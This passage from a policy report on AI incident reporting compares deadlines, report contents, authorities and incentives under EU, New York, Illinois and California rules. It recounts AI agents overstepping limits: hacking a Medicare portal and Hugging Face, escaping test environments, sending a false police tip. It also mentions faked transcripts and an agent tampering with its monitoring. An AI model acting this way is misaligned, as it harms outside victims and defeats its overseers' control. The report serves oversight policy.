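| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | None | Updates every 4 weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution |

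The New York wording is from the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). The Illinois wording is from the bill published by the Illinois General Assembly, and Crowell & Moring quote the same phrase from the enacted law.

The Code gives signatories longer to report a death than a hacked server. This is probably because a power cut or a break-in can spread while officials wait, whereas it takes time to find out whether a model contributed to someone's death. The ten-day limit for a death matches the one that, according to Latham & Watkins, the AI Act sets for high-risk systems. The Dutch organisation ALLAI (2025) describes the Code's two-day and fifteen-day limits, and the law firm BCLP describes the five-day limit.

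The states' 24-hour rule has a gap. It applies when a developer discovers that "a critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk, so the event must already meet the definition, and three of the definition's four clauses require that harm has happened. If an agent took over the valves of a chemical plant, the rule, read literally, would not require a warning until somebody was hurt, unless the agent had also deceived its developer in the way the deception clause describes. Any sensible developer would call the emergency services anyway, but legislators could easily close the gap by applying the rule to any event that involves a frontier model and puts lives in imminent danger.

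### Four possible starting points

A legislature can start the clock at any of four moments:

- **occurrence**, when the event happens;
- **first alert**, when a monitor, an employee or an outsider first signals that something may be wrong;
- **reasonable belief**, when the company knows enough for a sensible person to think that a reportable incident has happened;
- **confirmed determination**, when the company formally concludes that one has.

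In a hypothetical case, an agent escapes its test environment at 09:00 on 1 March 2027 and changes the settings of a warehouse's refrigeration system. Ammonia leaks and injures a worker. On 11 March a monitor flags the agent's connection in old logs. On 13 March an engineer confirms what the agent changed, and the warehouse tells the company about the worker. On 25 March a company committee formally concludes that this was a critical safety incident.

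| Clock starts at | Date | 72 hours end on | 15 days end on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | 1 March | 4 March | 16 March |
| First alert | 11 March | 14 March | 26 March |
| Reasonable belief | 13 March | 16 March | 28 March |
| Confirmed determination | 25 March | 28 March | 9 April |

If a company makes its determination 12 days after it first has reasonable belief, a 72-hour limit that runs from the determination ends on the same day as a 15-day limit that runs from reasonable belief. A short deadline therefore does little to speed up reporting if the company decides when the clock starts.

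In this case, New York and Illinois would require a report by 16 March. A company that had signed the EU's Code would have until 18 March if the Code covered the event, because cyberattacks fall under its five-day limit. California's deadline is uncertain because the legislature did not define "discovering". The state could argue that the company discovered the incident when it learned of the agent's intrusion and the injury, which would make the report due by 28 March. The deadline would be 9 April if, as the company could argue, it discovered a *critical safety incident* only when it knew that every part of the definition applied. The first reading is better, because people ordinarily discover an event before they decide how the law classifies it.

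New York's trigger for the deadline changed twice. The 2025 bill started the clock when a developer learned of an incident or of facts supporting a reasonable belief that one had occurred, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. By December 2025, the agreed deadline ran only from a determination, according to Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025). The amended act contains both triggers, joined by "or". The sensible reading is that the clock starts at whichever comes first. If a developer could choose the later one, the words about reasonable belief would have little effect, because a determination nearly always comes later. Illinois avoids this ambiguity by leaving determinations out.

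Reasonable belief is the best of the four because a developer that knows the facts cannot delay the deadline by declining to draw an obvious conclusion. However, the clock does not start until the developer learns those facts, and neither state limits how long it can take to investigate an alert. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) advises companies to make sure they can tell a technical bug from a critical safety incident in time for the 72-hour deadline. But strictly, the 72 hours begin only once the company has the facts it needs to tell them apart, so a slow investigation postpones the deadline. This matters most for the deception clause, where a company may spend weeks deciding whether an episode shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

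US securities law has a partial remedy. Securities and Exchange Commission rules adopted in 2023 give a listed company four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after determining that it is material, and require the company to make that determination without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. State legislators could add similar wording, or a fixed limit such as five days from the first alert.

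It is also unclear whose knowledge starts the clock. An engineer may read the decisive log days before a lawyer hears of it. Courts often treat what employees learn at work as known to the company, so the safe assumption is that the clock starts when the engineer reads the log. The question is harder when an AI reviewer reads the evidence and wrongly dismisses it, because no person has learned of the incident. Even so, a company should not get extra time because it has only software read its logs.

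The Code starts the clock when a developer becomes aware that its model was involved, which suits cases in which the victim notices the incident first. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents on 20 July 2026, so under the five-day limit a report would have been due by 25 July. If the clock had started with Hugging Face's announcement, four of the five days would have passed before OpenAI knew it had anything to report.

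### Detection delay and notification delay

The detection delay runs from an event until the company knows about it, and the notification delay runs from then until someone outside the company hears. The relative lengths of the two can differ considerably from case to case, as two examples from 2026 show.

On 18 July an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. It falsely claimed to recall seeing "someone matching the description" nearby. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model was making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms. The website's safeguards marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. Anthropic discovered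 the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

The breach in Australia was more serious. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. On 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from one government institute, the agent hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and took public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. It reported finding no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

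| | Philadelphia police tip | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 18 July | 19 June |
| Developer knew | 28 September | By 12 August |
| Developer told the victim | 7 October | 10 September |
| Detection delay | 72 days | Up to 54 days |
| Notification delay | 9 days | At least 29 days |

The Philadelphia police called "the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, but nearly all of that delay was in detection. The Australian prime minister's complaint that OpenAI took "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026) is fairer as a criticism of notification, because the company had the breach on record for about a month before it wrote to anyone in Canberra.

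Suppose a law had required both developers to notify the victim within 72 hours of discovery. The police would have heard on 1 October, six days sooner, and Services Australia by 15 August, 26 days sooner. The detection delays would have been exactly as long. (The state laws would not have helped in either case. Neither event injured anyone, and the ordinary report goes to a state office rather than to the victim.)

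A 72-hour deadline is not unreasonable. Anthropic says it began searching its test logs on 23 July, found three break-ins by the next day, and notified the affected organisations on Monday 27 July, although it could not immediately reach one of them. The two it reached had not noticed the break-ins.

In the Australian case, there was a further delay after notification because OpenAI emailed an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff found the email during a daily check almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived. A developer can meet a deadline by sending a message that nobody reads, so for a serious incident it should also telephone and get a named official to confirm receipt.

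### What could shorten the detection delay

A deadline that runs from discovery gives a company no reason to look for incidents. It may discourage looking, because the clock doesn't start if the company never searches its logs.

The direct answer is a duty to monitor, which the EU's Code partly imposes. The Future of Life Institute notes that signatories must watch outside sources such as news reports, research papers and incident databases, and must give users and other third parties a clear way to report incidents. These measures would help when a victim has gone public, as Hugging Face did. They would not have helped with the police tip, because the police did not know there was anything to complain about, and the problem could only have been found in Anthropic's own records.

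A legislature could therefore require developers to search the logs of their agents' outside activity at fixed intervals. A search every 30 days, if it works, would have cut the 72 days in the police case to 30 at most, and a weekly search would have cut them to seven. But a search can miss incidents. Anthropic wanted to disclose its July findings quickly, so it used an AI agent to pick out the transcripts to examine. The agent missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. One of them contained a break-in from January 2026, which the company found only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR.

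Under a "should have known" test, the clock starts when a reasonably careful company would have discovered the incident, even if the company involved did not. US health-privacy rules already work this way, treating a hospital as having discovered a data breach on the first day that reasonable diligence would have revealed it. For the Hugging Face breach, such a test might start the clock around 10 July, when the attack began, instead of 20 July, because a company that had followed up the warning signs in May would probably have been watching.

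The test is prone to hindsight bias. After a disaster, one ignored alert looks damning, but the reviewer may have dismissed a thousand similar alerts that week and been right about nearly all of them. A company also can't know its deadline in advance if a regulator will later decide when it should have known. And the regulator may struggle to get the evidence it needs. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter to Anthropic that the company had not released its logs or said how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised containers in the past year. To apply the test, a regulator would need that information and the legal power to demand it.

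The clock should ordinarily start at reasonable belief, and officials should use "should have known" only when deciding on penalties. A company that had met a published monitoring standard would then be safe from a penalty for late discovery, while any other company would have to explain why discovery took 72 days. Each report should also give the dates of the event, the first alert and the discovery, so that officials can compare detection delays across companies. Of these dates, the state forms collect only the date of the event.

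Companies can also cut off a model's means of causing harm while they improve their monitoring. After the police tip, Anthropic turned off internet access for Claude in all internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

### Deadlines in other industries

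Nuclear, cybersecurity and drug regulators have each settled on a different starting point.

| Regime | First report due | Clock starts at | What the first report must contain | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | 1 hour for a declared emergency; 4 or 8 hours for many other events | Declaration of the emergency; otherwise occurrence | The emergency class, or the provision that makes the event reportable | Updates as conditions change; usually a written report within 60 days of discovery |
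| EU cybersecurity (NIS2 directive) | 24 hours | Awareness of a significant incident | Whether the operator suspects an unlawful or malicious act, and whether effects could cross borders | Fuller notice at 72 hours; final report a month after that |
| US critical infrastructure (2022 cyber incident act) | 72 hours | Reasonable belief | As far as known: systems affected, dates, impact, weaknesses exploited and who did it | Prompt updates when substantial new information emerges |
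| US drugs on the market | 15 days, for serious and unexpected reactions | First receipt of the information | An identifiable patient, an identifiable source, a suspect drug and a reaction | Follow-up within 15 days of new information |

The deadlines in two of the four regimes were unsettled in 2026. The US cyber incident act does not bind anyone until the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's final rule takes effect, and the agency had postponed that rule from October 2025 to May 2026. The nuclear deadlines come from the rule in force in 2025. They may have changed since, because a presidential order in May 2025 told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to finish overhauling its regulations by November 2026.

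Nuclear regulators can start the clock when an incident occurs because operators staff the control room day and night and have instruments that show when a pump has stopped. AI developers are far from having this kind of monitoring. Under a four-hour deadline from occurrence, Anthropic would already have been more than ten weeks late in reporting the police tip when it learned of it. Starting the clock at occurrence would be fair for AI only if live monitoring caught nearly every serious event. It might then be reasonable for a narrow class of incidents, such as an agent breaking out of a sealed test environment.

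The drug rule is the more useful model for now. A manufacturer does not have to show that its drug caused the reaction. Once it has the four facts, it must report first and investigate afterwards. The rule for clinical trials allows only seven days to report an unexpected reaction that is fatal or life-threatening. An equivalent minimum for AI might be an identifiable model, an affected person or system, a source for the information, and a description of what happened. An engineer could check these in minutes, without deciding whether the model had been deceptive or the risk had materially increased.

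### Speed against accuracy

Early reports are often wrong, and an authority that acts on a mistaken one may warn the wrong people. Anthropic published its first account of its break-ins a week after it began looking, and the account would have been much more accurate if the company had waited until September. Writing a report also takes time from the few people who understand the incident, just when they should be containing it.

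But waiting can do harm that better analysis can't undo. The Medicare portal contained a flaw that let an outsider run instructions on the server without a password. For almost a month after OpenAI recorded the breach, Services Australia did not know about the flaw, and anyone else who found it could have used it. The agency could have fixed the server without knowing why the agent had misbehaved, and OpenAI knew which server it was by 12 August.

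A law can ease the conflict between speed and accuracy by requiring the urgent facts at once and the cause later. EU cybersecurity law does this with staged reports, and the AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems file an incomplete first report, as Latham & Watkins note.

The state laws require a short first report but no updates. A developer that learns more "may file an amended report", but it could send California two sentences on day 15, spend six months establishing that the incident was far worse, and have no duty under these provisions to correct the record. The Code is much better because it requires updates every four weeks and a final report. On that schedule, the authority would have learned of Anthropic's fourth break-in and its change of mind about the cause through routine updates.

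A workable timetable for the states would require a phone call within 24 hours if people are in danger, and otherwise a one-page notice within 72 hours of reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Companies would then have to send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution. In the notice, the company would separate what it has confirmed from what it suspects, and list what it doesn't yet know. Fifteen days is too long to wait for this notice, though it would be a short deadline for a finished investigation.

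Developers will file early only if an honest mistake in the first notice has only minor consequences for them. Operators of American nuclear plants can retract a notification when later analysis shows that the event was not reportable, and they do so fairly often. AI developers should also be able to retract a notice if they give a written reason. The authority should keep the original notice so that it can see which companies often retract notices and why.

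## The report, the authority that receives it and the investigation

A developer can report on time and still tell the state very little, because the statute requires only four items on California's reporting form, according to the text on the legal research site CounselStack.

### A sample report

Suppose that an invented company, Larkfield AI, files this report:

> **Date:** 4 February 2027
>
> **Why it qualifies:** Loss of control of a frontier model, causing bodily injury.
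>
> **What happened:** During a test, an AI agent left its test environment and changed the settings of a lift in a Fresno office building. The lift moved while a technician was repairing it and broke the technician's arm. We have stopped the agent.
>
> **Internal use:** Yes.

The answers come to fewer than 60 words and would satisfy the statute. An investigator would still lack most of what matters.

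| Missing fact | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| Which model and version | Customers and outside testers may be running the same one. |
| How the agent got out | Larkfield's other tests may have the same opening. |
| How many agents got out, and what else they reached | Other lifts may still have the wrong settings. |
| The agent's instructions and written reasoning | These may show whether it knew that the lift was real. |
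| What stopped it, and when | If the technician hit an emergency switch, Larkfield's own safeguards had failed. |
| Which product controls the lift | Thousands of buildings may use a controller with the same flaw. |
| Whom else Larkfield has told | The building's owner may not know why the lift moved. |
| Which records Larkfield has saved | Any later investigation depends on them. |

A first report with little detail is acceptable if the authority can get the rest later, but in California later reports are optional. The four items are a minimum, so the office could add questions to its form, but a company could reply that it has no duty to answer them.

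Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice must report much more. They must identify the model, the harm and the victims, describe the chain of events and how they responded, and eventually explain the root cause, including any safeguards that failed.

Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reports that the federal cybersecurity agency has also made its form more detailed, drawing on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques hackers use. A shared catalogue helps an analyst see that two victims suffered the same kind of attack. There is no equally established catalogue of the ways AI agents misbehave, so two companies could describe the same kind of escape in such different words that a search would not connect their reports.

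### What California does with a report

The Office of Emergency Services must review Larkfield's report, but the legislature set no deadline for the review and did not specify what it involves. Members of the public can also file reports, which the office *may* review. This discretion spares a small staff from having to review large numbers of complaints about chatbots. But if Larkfield had not reported the incident, the state might have learned of it only through a report from the technician or the building's owner. The office should at least skim every public report for events that no developer has reported.

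The office or the attorney general may forward a report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. In the Fresno case, the state's workplace safety agency would be an obvious recipient. The list omits city governments, other states and private companies, so the office would have to warn the lift's manufacturer in its own words instead of passing on the report.

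Nobody can obtain the report through California's public records law. Within the office, only staff with a specific need to know may see reports related to internal use. CalMatters notes that even the copies legislators receive may lack information that companies call trade secrets. Some of this secrecy is justified because a full account of an escape could help someone repeat it. But it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether the office acted on a report.

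The public will instead get an annual summary of the incidents the office has reviewed. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's list of required agency reports. The office has to anonymise and aggregate the information, which is difficult when the law covers only a few companies and few events qualify. If the summary mentioned a broken arm and a lift in Fresno, anyone who had read the local news could identify Larkfield. Without those details, readers might learn only that one loss-of-control incident occurred. The first summary could also report no incidents, and readers would not know whether nothing had qualified or companies had failed to file. The office could make the summary more useful without identifying anyone by adding how many reports the public sent, how many the office forwarded and how long developers took to discover each incident.

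Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the expert report behind the law, told CalMatters that its effect depends heavily on the agencies that enforce it and their resources. California has started hiring people who know the subject. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services. According to that report, how incident information is triaged is one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

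### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's office will have more powers and resources. It will be able to make regulations and will charge large developers a share of its costs, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model, a large developer must file a statement that names its owners and gives contact details. The penalty for not keeping the statement current is $1,000 a day. The office should therefore already know whom to call when a report arrives. It could also use its rulemaking power to try to require a detailed follow-up report, which would fix the main defect of the four-item form.

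According to IRMI, the office may forward reports to other government entities and must consider sending them to the state's attorney general. This range of recipients is broader than California's list and would allow the office to warn a city or another state. The reports, and any copies the office sends to other agencies, are exempt from New York's freedom of information law. Neither state can exempt a copy held by a federal agency from the federal Freedom of Information Act, although that act has its own exemption for trade secrets.

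In Illinois, the attorney general and the Emergency Management Agency both receive reports directly, so the attorney general doesn't have to wait for another office to forward them. But a company will probably write more guardedly when it knows that the attorney general, who could take it to court, will read the report.

Unlike the state emergency offices, the EU's AI Office is part of the body that can fine the company. The Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain.

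### The federal channels

The last three of the ten voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and CISA cover reporting: coordinate with affected parties, notify government, and share information publicly. NSA's press release on the guidance (2026) describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent, but the definition in the guidance also includes incidents that affect nobody outside the company. Companies should work from the full definition, because an engineer who read only the press release might conclude that an agent's tampering with its own monitoring was not worth reporting.

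The White House was more forceful. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes its demand for immediate disclosure as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. The leaders of its AI task force warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". But according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), they discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting on 15 October.

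Emil Michael, the defence official in charge of the task force's reporting process, was still working on its protocols with AI companies in mid-November, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. The task force has 120 days, ending on 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. The separate federal rule on mandatory cyber-incident reports was awaiting White House review in November, and it would not cover incidents that involve no hacking.

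A single federal inbox, staffed at all hours and required to pass reports to the right agency, would be better than making developers choose among several offices during an emergency. It also matters who runs the inbox. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at NIST's AI centre, which helped write the guidance, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, and that this raised concerns about the centre's independence. The White House needs to hear about emergencies quickly, but it has political interests in the AI industry. Civil servants should therefore keep the original reports and judge the evidence themselves.

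### What victims are owed

Parnes (2026) argues in a December opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, that the federal guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". One of the guidance's ten practices covers coordinating with victims, and another advises developers to set up a channel for victims' reports. But the guidance is addressed mainly to organisations that train or test agents, and because it is voluntary, victims can't insist that developers follow it.

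The state laws do little to close this gap. Larkfield's ordinary report goes to the state of California, whose reporting provisions require neither Larkfield nor the state to tell the building's owner what the agent did. The owner needs to know which settings the agent changed, how it got in and whether it still has a working password. If the agent took tenants' personal data, the owner may have its own legal duty to notify them, and cannot do so accurately without Larkfield's logs.

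The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, asks organisations whether their response plans cover a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what they owe customers. But an organisation with such a plan still can't make the developer answer. Legislators should require developers to notify identifiable victims as soon as they notify the state, give them the technical facts they need to repair the damage, and name an engineer they can contact.

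### When a federal standard can replace California's

California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's reporting duty. The document's standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer that declares it will follow the designated document meets California's reporting duty as long as it does so, and violates California law if it does not. The office must withdraw the designation if the document no longer meets the conditions.

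Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become enforceable in California against a company that chose to rely on it. The October guidance is a poor candidate, though, because a control incident does not include the theft of weights by human hackers, which California's definition covers if someone is injured. No federal standard for reporting such incidents existed when Davis Polk wrote about New York's version of this arrangement.

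More worryingly, the federal standard does not have to require any report to California. If Larkfield had switched to a federal standard, the Office of Emergency Services might have learned of the Fresno injury from the newspapers. New York's legislature avoided this by requiring developers to send the state's office a copy of each federal report when they file it. California should add the same requirement, since developers would only have to send one extra email.

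### What an authority can do next

In workshop slides, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes incident reporting as typically one-way, from company to authority. That is true of the state laws, but an official who has the Fresno report has eight questions and needs a way to get answers.

| Authority | Can it demand more information? | Can it order changes or a stop? | Maximum penalty for not reporting |
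|---|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | No such power in the reporting provisions | No such power in the reporting provisions | $1 million per violation, which the attorney general must seek in court |
| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | Yes, for disclosure statements; possibly for incidents, if it makes a rule | No such power in the reporting provisions | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, which the attorney general must seek in court |
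| European Commission | Yes, including access to the model | Yes | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House task force | It can ask | No | None specified |

State attorneys general can also issue subpoenas under their general powers, as California's did with OpenAI, but a subpoena is slow and its recipient can contest it in court. These provisions do not allow California's emergency officials or New York's regulators to order a developer to pause a dangerous model. In November, California's governor recommended a power to order an immediate shutdown, but legislators have not yet enacted it.

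For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the Commission's maximum penalty is the equivalent of $600 million, compared with California's $1 million, which such a company takes in every 26 minutes. The state penalties apply to violations such as failing to report an incident or follow a published framework, not to the incident itself.

The Commission can require a provider to hand over documents and fine it for a misleading answer. It can also evaluate the model directly and then require the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market.

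The Commission has begun to use these powers. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's break-ins, asking among other things whether their agents had hit any organisations based in the EU. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). These could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

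The AI Act's exemption for research is again the main obstacle. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Legal experts had already questioned in October how far that theory reaches. If the Commission wins, the EU will be able to punish the poor testing practices that led to the break-ins, as well as late or missing reports. If it loses, the strongest regulator in the table may have little power over models until they reach the market, even though most of the summer's known incidents happened in testing.

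### Independent investigation

Even an authority with strong powers may lack the skill to work out why an agent misbehaved. GovAI recommends that lawmakers require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and notes that the EU's reporting regime does not. California's reporting provisions don't require such investigations either.

The Hugging Face breach shows why outside investigators are useful and how a voluntary arrangement limits them. METR and Redwood Research uncovered the faked transcripts but examined almost nothing beyond a single week. An investigator with legal authority could have asked for the earlier records.

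Deciding who should investigate is harder. Companies can't be left to judge themselves, and Anthropic's withdrawal of its first account shows that even a candid company can misread its own model. Outside evaluators know the technology but depend on the developers for access. Government experts may have a conflict of interest too. AISI is one of the most capable public bodies in the field, but it ran the test in which Mythos 5 attacked an outside programmer, so it could not have investigated that incident independently.

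*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Auditors may well prevent some incidents by finding weak controls beforehand. But they are poorly suited to investigating incidents, because a firm that wants the developer to renew its contract has a financial reason not to write that the developer ignored warnings for six weeks.

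The US National Transportation Safety Board offers a better model. It investigates air accidents but does not regulate airlines, so it can criticise the regulator as well. Manufacturers contribute engineers and technical knowledge, but the board determines the probable cause. An AI equivalent could be small, with a dozen investigators funded by a levy like New York's. They could take a few cases a year, chosen for potential as well as actual harm. They should set the scope of each investigation, have the power to demand records, and work on the developer's premises so that secrets stay there. The developer could correct factual errors in the draft report but not veto its conclusions.

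The main objection to such investigations is that AI changes too quickly. Air accident investigations often take a year or more, and a developer may replace a model twice in that time. Investigators would therefore need to publish urgent findings within weeks and the full explanation later. This is realistic, since AISI and Anthropic had both published detailed replays of the July incident by October.

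Investigations need evidence, which is another reason to adopt GovAI's proposal on preserving data. New York requires developers to keep the unredacted versions of their published safety documents for five years, but its incident-reporting provisions set no period for keeping incident logs. Once a developer files a report, it should have to keep every relevant record until the authority releases it from that duty.

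The preserved evidence should include the exact version of the model, because investigators can't replay an incident on its successor. Storing it is cheap, since a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on one ordinary hard drive. Keeping it secure is harder, because every saved copy is another that a thief could steal.

### Making sure the fault gets fixed

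Finally, GovAI recommends that developers be required to plan how to fix failures, that someone check whether they carry out the plans, and that the whole industry learn the lessons. The checking is essential, as the agents' second message board at OpenAI showed. In the Fresno case, an official should ask Larkfield to rerun the test under the same conditions, in a sealed environment, and show that the agent can no longer get out.

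An authority also needs to know what happened to each recommendation. US law requires the secretary of transportation to answer every recommendation from the safety board in writing within 90 days. AI developers could have the same 90 days to accept a recommendation and give a date for the change, or to refuse it and explain why. Officials would not need technical expertise to notice that a company had missed the date it gave.

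OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach led Anthropic to find its own break-ins, which is good evidence that sharing lessons works. GovAI observes that the EU's reporting regime does not require developers to share such lessons routinely. The Frontier Model Forum has a channel for members to exchange information about weaknesses such as jailbreaks, but smaller developers and government testers need the same warnings.

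A warning can be useful without revealing secrets. After the Fresno incident, the state could tell every developer within a week that an agent had reached building controls through a particular kind of gateway error, and ask each to check for it, without naming Larkfield or describing the design of its test environment. The lift's manufacturer should get the details of any flaw in its controller first, with time to repair it before anyone publishes them.

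## Under-reporting, over-reporting and protection for those who report

An investigation can't start until somebody reports the incident, and the company that knows most about it often has the most to lose by reporting it. A frank account of what failed helps anyone who wants to sue, while an incident that no outsider has noticed may never become public. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad legal requirement in the United States for developers to publicly disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Companies currently decide how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

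A legal duty with a large penalty gives a company more reason to report incidents, but it can also lead the company to report everything, and the important reports then get lost among the rest.

### When silence pays

Suppose that a company discovers that one of its agents has damaged another firm's systems, and that the law requires a report. Its lawyers make these estimates, all invented:

- If the incident becomes known, lawsuits and lost business will cost $50 million.
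- A report has a 40% chance of leading to that, for example because the victim's lawyers obtain a copy.
- If the company stays silent, there is a 10% chance that outsiders find out anyway.
- If they do, having hidden the incident will cost another $21 million: a $1 million fine and $20 million in further damages and lost trust.

The expected cost of reporting is 0.4 × $50 million, or $20 million. The expected cost of silence is 0.1 × $71 million, or $7.1 million. A company that cared only about money would keep quiet unless the chance of discovery was above 28% (20 ÷ 71).

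| What changes | Cost of reporting | Cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $20 million | $7.1 million | Silence |
| The fine rises to $600 million | $20 million | $67 million | Reporting |
| The chance of discovery rises to 50% | $20 million | $35.5 million | Reporting |
| Legal protection cuts the chance that a report leads to lawsuits to 10% | $5 million | $7.1 million | Reporting |

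Raising the fine for failing to report can also lead companies to report trivial events. Suppose an agent reads one file that it had no permission to read. The company is nearly sure that it doesn't have to report this, but sees a one-in-1,000 chance that a regulator will later disagree and impose the full fine. Filing a report takes $2,000 of staff time and carries no risk of a lawsuit, because nobody was harmed. With a $1 million fine, the expected cost of not filing is $1,000, so the company doesn't file. With a $600 million fine, the expected cost is $600,000, and the company should file whenever the chance of being fined is above one in 300,000. If it has 10,000 such events a year, the authority will receive 10,000 useless reports.

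A company can over-report trivial incidents and under-report grave ones, because reporting a grave incident is likely to hurt it more. An authority that receives more reports each year therefore can't assume that it is hearing about the worst incidents.

Real companies do not decide purely on expected cost. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach although California did not require it to. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later. But legislators also have to write the duty for companies that are less candid, or that might become less candid in a bad year.

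### Drug reactions that doctors don't report

Medicine has the best evidence on under-reporting, because researchers can count the missing reports. They find adverse reactions independently, for example by going through hospital records, and then check how many were reported to the drug regulator. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. For serious reactions, the median was 80% in studies of family doctors and 95% in hospital studies.

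*Determinants of Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Lopez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2009) found that the most common factors were ignorance of what to report, lack of time or interest, and reluctance to report a mere suspicion. Legal protection would not have fixed any of these, and fear of being sued does not seem to be the main reason for under-reporting.

Most of these doctors were busy and rarely saw a reportable reaction, and many of the schemes were voluntary. A frontier developer can employ full-time staff to file reports, so ignorance and lack of time are poor excuses. Developers are more likely to share the doctors' reluctance to report a mere suspicion, since the cause of an AI incident can stay uncertain for months. A low number of reports could mean that a company had few incidents or that it failed to report them. To find out which, an inspector could use the same research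 method, searching a random sample of the developer's logs for incidents and checking how many the company had reported.

### Banks that report too much

American banks show the opposite problem, over-reporting. A bank generally has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report when it suspects that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves a crime. Regulators have imposed very large fines on banks that failed to file, but a bank faces no penalty for filing a useless report. Many banks therefore file to protect themselves, a practice called defensive filing. In the 2023 fiscal year, the Treasury received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports.

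*Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), a survey of 19 large banks by their trade group, the Bank Policy Institute, found that they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports in 2017. Among banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. That figure comes from an industry that wants lighter rules, and it understates how useful the reports are, because investigators can search the Treasury's database without contacting the bank. A 2020 Government Accountability Office survey of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies found that more than 72% had used bank reports in their investigations. The reports are useful to investigators, but there are too many of them to work as an alarm.

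Előd Takáts, an economist, modelled over-reporting by banks in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). As fines for missed reports rise, banks report transactions that are less suspicious, and each report becomes less useful to investigators. Past some point, higher fines reduce the amount of crime the government catches. Takáts suggests lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report. A fee would be a mistake for AI, where the state wants to encourage a small number of reports about grave events, but the warning about fines still applies. The largest penalties should be for hiding a serious incident, not for misjudging a borderline one.

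Regulators of frontier AI deal with only a handful of developers, so an official can call each one and explain which of last month's reports were useless. Treasury officials can't do the same for the banks that filed 4.6 million reports.

### How aviation protects pilots

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's crew never heard about the near miss.

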